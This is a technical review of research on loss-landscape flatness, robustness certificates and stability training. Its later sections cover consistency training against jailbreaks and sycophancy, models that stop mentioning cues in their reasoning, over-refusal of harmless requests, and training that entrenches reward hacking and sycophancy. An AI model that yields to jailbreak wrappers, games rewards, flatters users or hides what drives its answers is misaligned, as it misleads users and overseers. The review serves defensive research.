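In *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025) argue that sharpness reflects the function a model has learned. They trained small networks to separate points on an inner circle from points on an outer one, with 100 networks for each of ten distances between the circles. Every network classified all the test points correctly, but the networks were sharper when the circles were closer together. When the classes are close, a network has to change its answer over a shorter distance, which makes it more sensitive.

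Training on random labels also led the networks to sharper minima, by orders of magnitude when measured by relative flatness, and these networks did badly on new points. Sharpness can therefore result from memorising noise, but it does not prove that a network has memorised its data.

One study compared three kinds of network, trained on image datasets from ten matched starting points, with and without regularisation. The regularisation methods included weight decay, which keeps weights small, augmentation, which trains on altered copies of the images, and sharpness-aware minimisation, which is meant to find flat minima. The regularised models were often sharper than the plain ones. They also tended to do better on new images and on images with common corruptions such as noise or JPEG compression, and to be better calibrated, meaning that their confidence more closely matched how often they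 were right. No attacker chose the corruptions, so these results are evidence only about average-case stability.

The relationship between flatness and generalisation depended on how the networks were trained. Among networks trained without regularisation, flatter ones had a smaller gap between training and test performance. Among those trained with both augmentation and sharpness-aware minimisation, flatness made no clear difference to the gap. A study of only the unregularised networks would have suggested that flatness is a sign of good generalisation.

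Confidence may explain part of this result. A network that is 99.9% confident on its training images but right on only 90% of new ones is flat and badly calibrated. Regularisation that makes it less confident would improve its calibration and increase κ. Mason-Williams and colleagues attribute the greater sharpness to the complexity of the learned function. Both explanations could be true.

### Flatness and grokking

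The strongest recent argument that flatness matters for performance on new data comes from grokking, in which a network memorises its training examples and only much later begins to get new ones right. In *Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not*, Han, Adilova and colleagues (2025) trained a two-layer transformer on modular arithmetic for a million steps, holding out half of the problems. Relative sharpness stayed high during memorisation and fell steeply around when the network began to solve the held-out problems. Neural collapse, in which the features of each class converge to a single point, had already begun during memorisation, and suppressing it in another experiment did not harm performance on new data.

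To test whether flatness is a cause, Han and colleagues subtracted a multiple of κ from the loss, which rewards sharpness. A convolutional network trained this way on CIFAR-10 stayed at about 60% accuracy on new images, compared with 78% for the best result. For a vision transformer on 100 ImageNet classes, the figures were 38% and 43%. When they removed the reward partway through training, accuracy recovered, and on CIFAR-10 κ fell from 2,210 to 1.9.

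The experiment changed more than sharpness. Because κ is larger when the model is unsure, rewarding a large κ also rewards uncertainty, which works directly against the ordinary loss, as Han and colleagues acknowledge. The recovery also relied on standard regularisation, which they applied after removing the reward. They note that encouraging extra flatness does not substantially improve performance, so flatness would at most be necessary, not sufficient.

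Opazo (2026), in *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function*, found a further problem with κ. Adding the same vector to every row of W changes ‖W‖² but leaves the softmax probabilities the same, because it adds the same number to every logit. With one feature and two classes, weights of 1 and −1 give exactly the same probabilities as 11 and 9, yet ‖W‖² rises from 2 to 202. This shift changes the simplified κ but not relative flatness as Petzka and colleagues defined it.

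Opazo took 45 pairs of models that made identical predictions but differed in this way, and trained each model for one step with the reward for sharpness. Afterwards, the two models in every pair made different predictions. Subtracting the average row from W before computing κ removed the discrepancy. In longer runs on CIFAR-10, the original reward lowered accuracy by 10.6 percentage points on average, and accuracy recovered after Opazo removed the reward. On modular addition, no run that began to generalise showed the 3,000-step delay that Opazo had set as the criterion, although three other runs had still not generalised by step 100,000. These results leave open whether flatness is necessary for good performance on new data.

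### From weight changes to input changes

There is a direct mathematical link between flatness and stability to changed inputs. Suppose a network's first layer multiplies the input x by a matrix W. Changing the input by δ gives

W(x + δ) = Wx + Wδ.

Changing the weights by U gives

(W + U)x = Wx + Ux.

If Ux = Wδ, the rest of the network receives the same numbers in both cases, so the output is the same. The smallest U that achieves this is

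U = Wδxᵀ/‖x‖², which has length ‖Wδ‖/‖x‖.

If x has length 50, W at most doubles the length of any vector, and δ has length 0.5, the matching weight change has length at most 0.02. If no change to the first layer's weights of length up to 0.02 raises the loss on x by more than 0.1 nats, then no input change of length up to 0.5 does either. This holds exactly, whatever the later layers compute.

However, the condition is much stricter than ordinary flatness. U depends on x, so the loss must be flat for that input, whereas flatness usually refers to the average loss over the training data. With 50,000 training examples, a weight change that raises the loss on one example by 5 nats and doesn't change the others raises the average by only 0.0001 nats. The loss must also be flat in the direction of every such U, and random noise in the weights will rarely point in a damaging direction. Even when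 the condition holds, it protects only the inputs tested, up to the radius tested.

The link is looser in transformers because the residual stream carries the embedding past the first layer. Changing that layer's weights therefore can't fully imitate a change to the embedding, but changing the embedding weights can, as Chen and colleagues pointed out.

### A certificate and its counterexample

Walter and colleagues applied the same idea to a network's last layer to derive a certificate from κ. Their argument has four steps:

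1. Let h be the features of input x, with length at least r, and let the feature extractor have Lipschitz constant L. Changing the input by a length of at most δ then changes h by at most a fraction Δ = Lδ/r of its length.
2. The new features can be written as h + ΔAh, where A is a matrix that rotates or reflects vectors without changing their length.
3. Since W(h + ΔAh) = (W + ΔWA)h, the input change has the same effect as a weight change of length Δ‖W‖.
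4. Expanding the loss around W gives rise in loss ≤ Δ‖W‖‖G‖ + ½Δ²κ + a remainder that grows as Δ³, where G is the gradient of this example's loss with respect to W.

They then assumed that the model is at a minimum and dropped the term with G. With k classes and m features, this leaves

rise in loss ≤ (L²κ/2r²) δ² + (kmL⁶/24r³) δ³.

Solving for δ gives a radius within which the loss should stay below a chosen tolerance, and the radius grows as κ shrinks. Walter and colleagues presented the radius as a way to show how flatness affects robustness, not as a tight guarantee.

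Opazo showed that the step in which G disappears is wrong. At a minimum of the average loss, the examples' gradients sum to zero, but the individual gradients are usually not zero. The counterexample has two classes and three training examples, all with the number 1 as input. Two have label 1 and one has label 0. The best possible model gives label 1 a probability of 2/3, which is a logit gap of log 2, or 0.693. The slope of the loss with respect to that gap is −1/3 for each example with label 1 and 2/3 for the one with label 0, so the slopes cancel.

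Changing the input of an example with label 1 from 1 to 0.99 shrinks the logit gap slightly and raises the loss on that example by 0.00232. The bound allows a rise of at most 0.000011, less than 1/210 of the actual rise. For a tolerance of 0.0001, the formula certifies a radius of 0.03, but this change of 0.01 raises the loss by 23 times the tolerance.

The missing term accounts for nearly the whole rise. The loss on this example has a slope of 0.231 as the input shrinks, so the term contributes 0.231 × 0.01 = 0.00231. A bound that starts with δ² cannot cover a rise proportional to δ when δ is small, because δ² shrinks faster. If the change in this example were ten times smaller, the rise in loss would be about 2,000 times the bound. Assuming that each example is at its own minimum would not fix the certificate. Cross-entropy loss has no such minimum at finite weights, because the probability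 of the correct label can always get a little closer to 1.

The arithmetic is correct and easy to check by hand. It refutes the certificate as stated, but not the version of the inequality in step 4, which keeps G.

Opazo's repaired bound keeps the slope and replaces κ. If the features change by d,

rise in loss ≤ ‖g‖ ‖d‖ + (D²/8) ‖d‖²,

where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the features and D the largest distance between any two rows of W. For a tolerance ε, the certified radius in feature space is

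2ε / ( ‖g‖ + √(‖g‖² + D²ε/2) ).

Dividing by L gives a radius for the input. In the counterexample, the repaired bound allows a rise of 0.00232, almost exactly the true rise. For a tolerance of 0.0001, it gives a radius of 0.00043, about a seventieth of the original radius.

The omission also matters in trained networks. Using five CIFAR-10 classifiers and 2,048 test images, Opazo moved each image's features in the direction that raises the loss fastest. For changes of up to 0.3% of the features' length, the loss always rose by more than the curvature term. At a tolerance of 0.1 nats, the radius based on curvature alone was too large in 24% of cases. The repaired bound always held, but for changes of 1% it was typically 38 times the actual rise.

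Flatness plays almost no part in the repaired bound. The bound depends on the slope at the input and the distances between the rows of the last layer, and it does not include the curvature at the trained weights. It still requires a Lipschitz constant for the rest of the network, and no useful one is known for transformers.

### Flat regions where the model is wrong

Walter and colleagues' experiments do not depend on the certificate, and they are better evidence about what flatness can show. They attacked image classifiers in small steps and recorded relative sharpness at each step. Sharpness rose, peaked where the model gave two classes about equal probability, and then fell almost to zero while the loss kept rising. The altered images reached flat regions where the model gave a wrong class high probability, which Walter and colleagues call the uncanny valley. The formula for κ explains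 this pattern, since p(1 − p) is largest when p is 50% and zero when p is 0 or 100%. They saw some similar paths when they attacked the chat models Vicuna, Llama 2 and Guanaco.

Another experiment shows that it is easy to make a network flatter without making it more robust. Walter and colleagues multiplied the last layer of a CIFAR-10 classifier by numbers up to 100, which has the same effect as lowering the temperature. At a factor of 100, accuracy under a standard attack rose from 0% to 93%, the same as on unaltered images. But multiplying every logit by the same positive number does not change which class ranks first, so the scaled networks still misclassified every altered image that the original had misclassified. The attack failed only because scaling left almost no gradient for it to follow.

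With a high scaling factor, the loss stayed nearly constant for some distance around an image and then rose suddenly. A tester who used the loss as the metric would record a larger stable region, even though the predicted class changed at the same distance as before scaling.

A more robust network is not necessarily flatter. Walter and colleagues also examined an adversarially trained network, whose loss stayed level over distances about 20 times as long as in an ordinary network. Its curvature was still slightly higher, at 1.0 compared with 0.6, because the network was less confident in its predictions.

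### Augmentation, flatness and robustness

In *A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness*, Yoo and Yoon (2025) extend the link between weights and inputs to augmentation. They argue that every small ball of input changes has a corresponding ball of weight changes with the same effects, and that the ratio of their sizes depends on how sensitive the model is to each kind of change. A model that fits slightly altered images should therefore also be at a flatter minimum. The argument applies only if the augmentation produces some images very close to the originals, which not every method does.

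The theorem compares the sharpest solution that fits all the altered images with the sharpest that fits the originals. Adding images rules out some solutions, so the sharpest one left can't be sharper than before. This does not show that training with augmentation will find a flatter minimum than training without it.

For networks trained on CIFAR-10, their measurements were:

| Augmentation | Local sharpness | PAC-Bayes sharpness | Error on corrupted images | Error under Euclidean attack | Error under per-pixel attack |
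|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.3 | 167 | 30.5% | 77.7% | 98.5% |
| AugMix | 7.4 | 117 | 15.2% | 70.7% | 99.6% |
| RandAugment | 7.3 | 114 | 19.7% | 76.3% | 99.9% |
| PixMix | 9.2 | 105 | 10.6% | 65.2% | 99.5% |
| DeepAugment | 11.1 | 67 | 31.9% | 91.1% | 100% |
| StyleAug | 19.8 | 123 | 30.5% | 91.1% | 100% |

AugMix, RandAugment and PixMix produce some images very close to the originals, but DeepAugment and StyleAug produce almost none on this dataset. As Yoo and Yoon predicted, the first three gave flatter minima on both measures and much lower error on corrupted images.

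Within the table, though, flatness predicts robustness poorly. DeepAugment gave by far the flattest minimum on the PAC-Bayes measure, yet it did worse than no augmentation on all three tests. PixMix was the most robust to corruption but only the third flattest by local sharpness. Training on altered images could also produce both flatness and robustness without either causing the other.

The methods protected much less against attacks than against corruption. No method reduced the error under the per-pixel attack, which stayed close to 100%. On a reduced version of ImageNet, PixMix lowered the error on corrupted images by 13 percentage points but raised the error under the Euclidean attack by nearly 6.

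Curvature can be measured directly with respect to the input instead of the weights, but a flatter function is not always a better one. When Poschl trained networks on handwritten digits with more and more wrong labels, the networks learned less, so their outputs became smoother and their accuracy fell. The correlation between sharpness and test error was −0.91.

Flatness of the loss on attacked images may be more informative about robustness. In *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima* (2021), Stutz and colleagues write that flatness of the ordinary loss can't be expected to correlate with robustness. They instead measured how the loss on attacked images changes when the weights are perturbed, and found that this flatness declined as adversarially trained networks began to overfit. The measurement requires attacking the inputs again for each perturbed copy of the weights,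 so a tester with enough compute for it can also measure robustness directly.

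## Training for larger stable regions

A developer can enlarge a stable region by perturbing the model during training and rewarding it for still behaving well. Training minimises either the average loss over random perturbations or the largest loss over all perturbations up to a chosen size. Estimating the average takes only one random draw per step, while finding the largest loss requires a search.

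### Training against weight changes

Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which Foret and colleagues proposed in 2020, looks for weights w whose whole neighbourhood has low loss:

minimise over w the largest L(w + ε) with ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ.

Each training step has two parts:

1. Compute the gradient g at w and move uphill by the full radius, to w + ρg/‖g‖.
2. Compute the gradient at that point, go back to w, and use this second gradient for an ordinary downhill step.

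In the earlier two-weight example, where the loss is ½(w₁w₂ − 1)², the points (1, 1.01) and (10, 0.101) both have a loss of 0.00005. With ρ = 0.05, the uphill move raises the loss to 0.003 at the first point and 0.13 at the second, so SAM favours the first. The second gradient roughly doubles the computation needed for training.

SAM often improves accuracy on new images, but flatter minima may not be the reason. When Mason-Williams and colleagues trained networks with SAM, the networks often ended at sharper minima. SAM lowers the loss at one point per step, approximately the worst one nearby, and this doesn't necessarily reduce other measures of sharpness.

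One alternative explanation is that SAM changes which features a network learns. *Minor First, Major Last* (Moon, Si and Yun, 2026) studies simple linear networks in which each input feature passes through two weights. If both weights for a feature of size μ start at v, gradient descent increases them at a rate proportional to μv, so the network comes to rely on the largest feature. Under a variant of SAM that moves every weight by the same amount ρ, the rate is proportional to μ(v − ρ). Weights that start above ρ grow, and the rest lose their influence. For example, if ρ = 1 and the weights start at 1.5 for a small feature and 0.5 for a large one, the network ends up relying only on the small feature. Standard SAM, like gradient descent, eventually favours the largest feature if it drives the loss to zero, but it can rely on smaller ones first. Whether relying on small features helps depends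 on how informative they are.

*SAM-on-the-Curve* (Calatrava, Zhang and Wang, 2026) applies SAM to a curve through weight space that joins two independently trained networks, training the curve so that points near it also have low loss. On severely blurred CIFAR-10 images, the network at the curve's midpoint was up to 6.09 percentage points more accurate than the one at the midpoint of an ordinary low-loss curve, though this is a gain in average-case stability only.

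Chen and colleagues trained against random weight changes. Before each forward pass, their optimiser adds fresh Gaussian noise to every weight. It computes the gradient of the loss at the noisy weights and uses it to update the original weights. This takes one forward and one backward pass, as in ordinary training. They trained the 127-million-parameter GPT-2 on web text for 300,000 steps with a noise level of σ = 0.01. Its loss was 2.97 nats, slightly worse than the 2.94 of a model trained with AdamW, a standard optimiser. Fine-tuning on Alpaca raised the loss on web text to 3.37 for the noise-trained model and 3.49 for the AdamW model, so noise training reduced forgetting from 0.55 nats to 0.40. On six other benchmarks, each fine-tuned model did better on three.

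In shorter runs, they also compared SAM and continuous dropout, which multiplies activations by random factors close to 1. They then fine-tuned the models on code. The losses on the original web text, in nats, were:

| Training method | Unperturbed | Noise of 0.02 on each weight | Fine-tuned, distance 1.1 | Fine-tuned, distance 3.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 3.05 | 3.68 | 5.04 | 8.07 |
| SAM, ρ = 1 | 3.08 | 3.32 | 3.21 | 5.55 |
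| Activation noise, σ = 0.1 | 3.06 | 3.25 | 7.05 | 11.72 |
| Weight noise, σ = 0.01 | 3.11 | 3.19 | 3.30 | 5.18 |

SAM protected best against forgetting when fine-tuning moved the weights a short distance, and training with weight noise protected best when fine-tuning moved them further. Chen and colleagues argue that resistance to random noise leads directly to less forgetting. The third row contradicts this, because the model trained with activation noise withstood weight noise better than the SAM model did, yet forgot much more than the AdamW model. These were small models without safety training, so the effect on refusals is unknown.

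### Constraining later fine-tuning

A developer can also leave a finished chat model as it is and restrict how fine-tuning changes it. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AsFT*, start from the difference d between the weights of the chat model and its base model. They split each change in the weights into a part along d and a remainder, and penalise the remainder:

loss = task loss + λ‖remainder‖².

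Their reason is that Llama 2 could move 13 times as far along d as along a harmful fine-tuning direction before it became unsafe. They fine-tuned its 7-billion-parameter chat version on four tasks, with 1,000 examples per task, a tenth of them harmful. The averages were:

| Method | Harmful replies | Task score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 35.5% | 63.1% |
| Safe LoRA, which projects the weight change afterwards | 14.5% | 62.2% |
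| Lisa, which limits how far the weights drift | 10.8% | 63.0% |
| AsFT | 6.9% | 65.6% |

On a news classification task with four models, AsFT cut harmful replies from 43.1% to 7.6% and lowered accuracy by only half a point. Any λ between 0.1 and 10 worked well.

The results are strong, but they don't establish that the direction d matters. Harmful updates were almost perpendicular to d (cosine about 0.0006), but in a space with so many dimensions, most useful updates probably are too. The penalty would then fall on nearly the whole update and act much like a limit on distance, and Lisa's result suggests that limiting distance already removes most of the harm. Penalising only the part along d did not reduce harmful replies, but that would be expected whether direction or distance matters. A control with an equally strong penalty on the entire update would help to show which one does.

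AsFT needs the base model's weights, which some developers don't publish. A substitute uses harmful data to find the direction to avoid. On the news task, an average of 9.0% of replies were harmful with the substitute, compared with 3.2% with full AsFT and 14.8% with ordinary fine-tuning.

### Training against altered inputs

Adversarial training searches for the worst input changes and trains on them. For a linear score f(x) = w·x + b and a correct label y of 1 or −1, the search has an exact answer. The worst change of length up to ε reduces the margin y·f(x) to

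y·f(x) − ε‖w‖.

Training on this reduced margin favours confident scores that change little when the input is perturbed. For a deep network, the search takes several gradient steps, and with ten of them each training step needs about eleven times as much computation. Increasing robustness also tends to lower accuracy on unaltered images, as Bunzel found.

Small distances mean little in text, so developers of language models often train on altered prompts instead. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, taught models to answer a prompt and its altered version alike. Their main method, which Chua and colleagues had introduced, has three steps:

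1. Wrap a clean prompt in text that should make no difference, such as a user's wrong guess at the answer or a jailbreak that asks the model to play a character.
2. Have the current model answer the clean prompt.
3. Fine-tune the model to give that same reply y to the wrapped prompt, by minimising −log p(y | wrapped prompt).

The method needs no adversarial search and no human-written replies. For jailbreaks, Irpan and colleagues kept only cases where the model refused the clean request but answered the wrapped one, which left 830 to 1,330 examples per model. For sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when users are wrong, the team trained on questions with a wrong suggestion added. Gemma 3 27B then avoided the suggested answer 79.5% of the time, up from 67.8%, and its accuracy on ordinary questions rose by about one percentage point.

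### Training on activations

Latent adversarial training, which Casper and colleagues proposed in 2024, searches for damaging changes to a model's hidden states and trains the model to behave well despite them. Hidden states are continuous, so searching them with gradients is easier than searching text. But some of the search can be wasted on states that no prompt produces.

Irpan and colleagues introduced a method without such a search. It minimises the average of

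‖h(wrapped) − h(clean)‖²

over all layers, where h is the residual stream and the clean values come from the model before training. Before trying this, they copied clean activations into Gemma 2 2B while it read prompts with a wrong suggestion. The model then avoided sycophancy 86% of the time instead of 49%. Training on every token position made the model's behaviour diverge, so they used only the tokens that both prompts have at the end.

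For jailbreaks, the two kinds of consistency training had these effects on Gemini 2.5 Flash:

| Measure | Before | Matching replies | Matching activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate on ClearHarm | 67.8% | 2.9% | 52.2% |
| Attack success rate on WildguardTest | 47.2% | 8.4% | 24.0% |
| Harmless requests answered on XSTest | 89.5% | 77.9% | 81.4% |
| Harmless requests answered on WildJailbreak | 98.1% | 73.1% | 95.2% |

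Training for matching replies stopped far more attacks but also caused more refusals of harmless requests. In Gemma 3 4B, this training pushed the clean and wrapped activations further apart even as the replies became more alike, so stable outputs don't require similar activations.

### Perturbations that training left out

A model can become stable under the perturbations it was trained on and remain fragile under others. Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, trained models to ignore one cue, an argument for a wrong answer that the user claims to have read. They then tested the models on harder questions with this cue and five others. In GPT OSS 20B, matching replies reduced the influence of the trained cue, but its average effect on the other five was no better than chance. It made the model more susceptible to the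 only cue that spanned two turns, in which the model's own previous reply contained a wrong answer. Llama 3.1 8B did improve on the other five cues.

The training also made both models less likely to mention a cue when it had changed their answer. The target replies came from prompts without the cue, so none of them mentioned it. Someone who monitors a model's reasoning could then miss the cause of a wrong answer.

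Imran and colleagues' alternative matches only how often a behaviour occurs. If p is its rate on the altered prompt and q its rate on the clean one, each reply to the altered prompt receives the reward

−(p − q)(t − p),

where t is 1 if the reply shows the behaviour and 0 otherwise. With p = 40% and q = 5%, a reply that follows the cue gets −0.21 and one that resists it gets +0.14. Mentioning the cue doesn't affect the reward. This method reduced the average influence of the held-out cues in both models and largely preserved their willingness to mention them. It used only 64 questions, compared with 2,048 for matching replies, but required 16,384 sampled replies.

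To test for this failure, a developer should hold out whole kinds of perturbation, including some that span several turns, and choose them before training starts, because testing new questions with a familiar cue is not enough. The developer should record how often the cue changes the answer and how often the reply mentions the cue, and should also run the clean prompt twice as a baseline. If a model picks a particular wrong answer 20% of the time with or without the cue, 16% of questions will seem to switch to that answer by chance.

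### Ignoring differences that matter

The training data plausibly caused Gemini's extra refusals. Every jailbreak example ended in a refusal, so a model could fit them all by refusing anything that looked like a jailbreak. Irpan and colleagues expect that adding harmless requests that look suspicious, with helpful replies, would reduce the problem. They did not test this because they wanted to compare the methods in isolation.

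A developer can test for it by putting harmless requests into the same wrappers as harmful ones, including held-out wrappers, and comparing refusals before and after training. The sample has to be large enough for a precise estimate. WildJailbreak contributed only 105 prompts, so the 95% interval around the 73.1% in the table runs from 64% to 82%. The test should also check answer quality, since a reply that isn't a refusal can still be useless.

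The more general failure is excessive invariance, in which a model gives the same answer even though the correct answer has changed. A model trained to ignore personal remarks might rightly ignore a user's guess at the solution to an equation, but also ignore a user's allergy when giving advice about medicine. Irpan and colleagues acknowledge that their training could reduce attention to detail in ways their evaluations missed.

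A model with this failure can score well on ordinary consistency tests, so a developer also needs pairs of prompts whose answers should differ. The prompts in each pair differ in one relevant detail but have the same style and length, as with "kill a process" and "kill a person". The pairs should come from topics outside the training data, and the original model should answer both prompts in each pair correctly. After training, a pair passes only if both answers are still correct, so a model that always gives the same answer would fail every pair. If 90 randomly chosen pairs all pass, the developer can say with 99% confidence that more than 95% of such pairs would pass.

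The equivalent test for images changes an image, within the training radius, so that people give it a different label. If the classifier still gives the original label, the radius was too large for that image.

### Making bad behaviour more stable

Consistency training teaches a model to treat altered prompts as it treats the clean prompt, whether or not that behaviour is wanted. If an unwanted behaviour occurs at rate c on clean prompts and w on altered ones, perfect consistency would change w to c. This reduces the behaviour on altered prompts if c is lower than w and raises it if c is higher. Irpan and colleagues avoided such an increase in their jailbreak training by keeping only prompts that the model refused when clean.

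Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, deliberately gave models bad habits and then applied consistency training. The average changes, in percentage points, were:

| Bad habit | Matching activations | Matching replies |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking, or gaming a test or scoring rule | −55.2 | −48.5 |
| Emergent misalignment | −17.2 | −17.5 |
| Sycophancy, here confirming a user's wrong arithmetic | +18.8 | +10.0 |

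The last figure could be due to chance, since sycophancy fell in 7 of the 20 runs. Africa and Mani explain the increases by noting that these models already replied sycophantically to clean prompts. This is plausible but may be incomplete, because the clean prompt in their published example only asks for the greatest common divisor of two numbers and offers no opinion to agree with.

They also tested five methods that train a model on its own replies, such as the reply it was most confident in. These usually increased sycophancy too. As a control, they trained models on their own most probable replies without selecting or revising them. This reduced reward hacking by 7.1 points and left sycophancy almost unchanged, so part of the benefit for reward hacking may come from self-training alone. Compliance with harmful requests, which training did not target, rose in 489 of 494 runs, from an average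 score of 0.003 to 0.113 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Before training, a developer should therefore measure every behaviour of concern on the clean prompts and remove the prompts that already produce bad replies. After training, the developer should repeat the measurements on held-out clean and altered prompts and compare the results with a control trained on the model's own replies. Testing on a small model may not be enough, because in Africa and Mani's exploratory runs at the 70-billion-parameter scale, methods that had reduced reward hacking in smaller models increased it.
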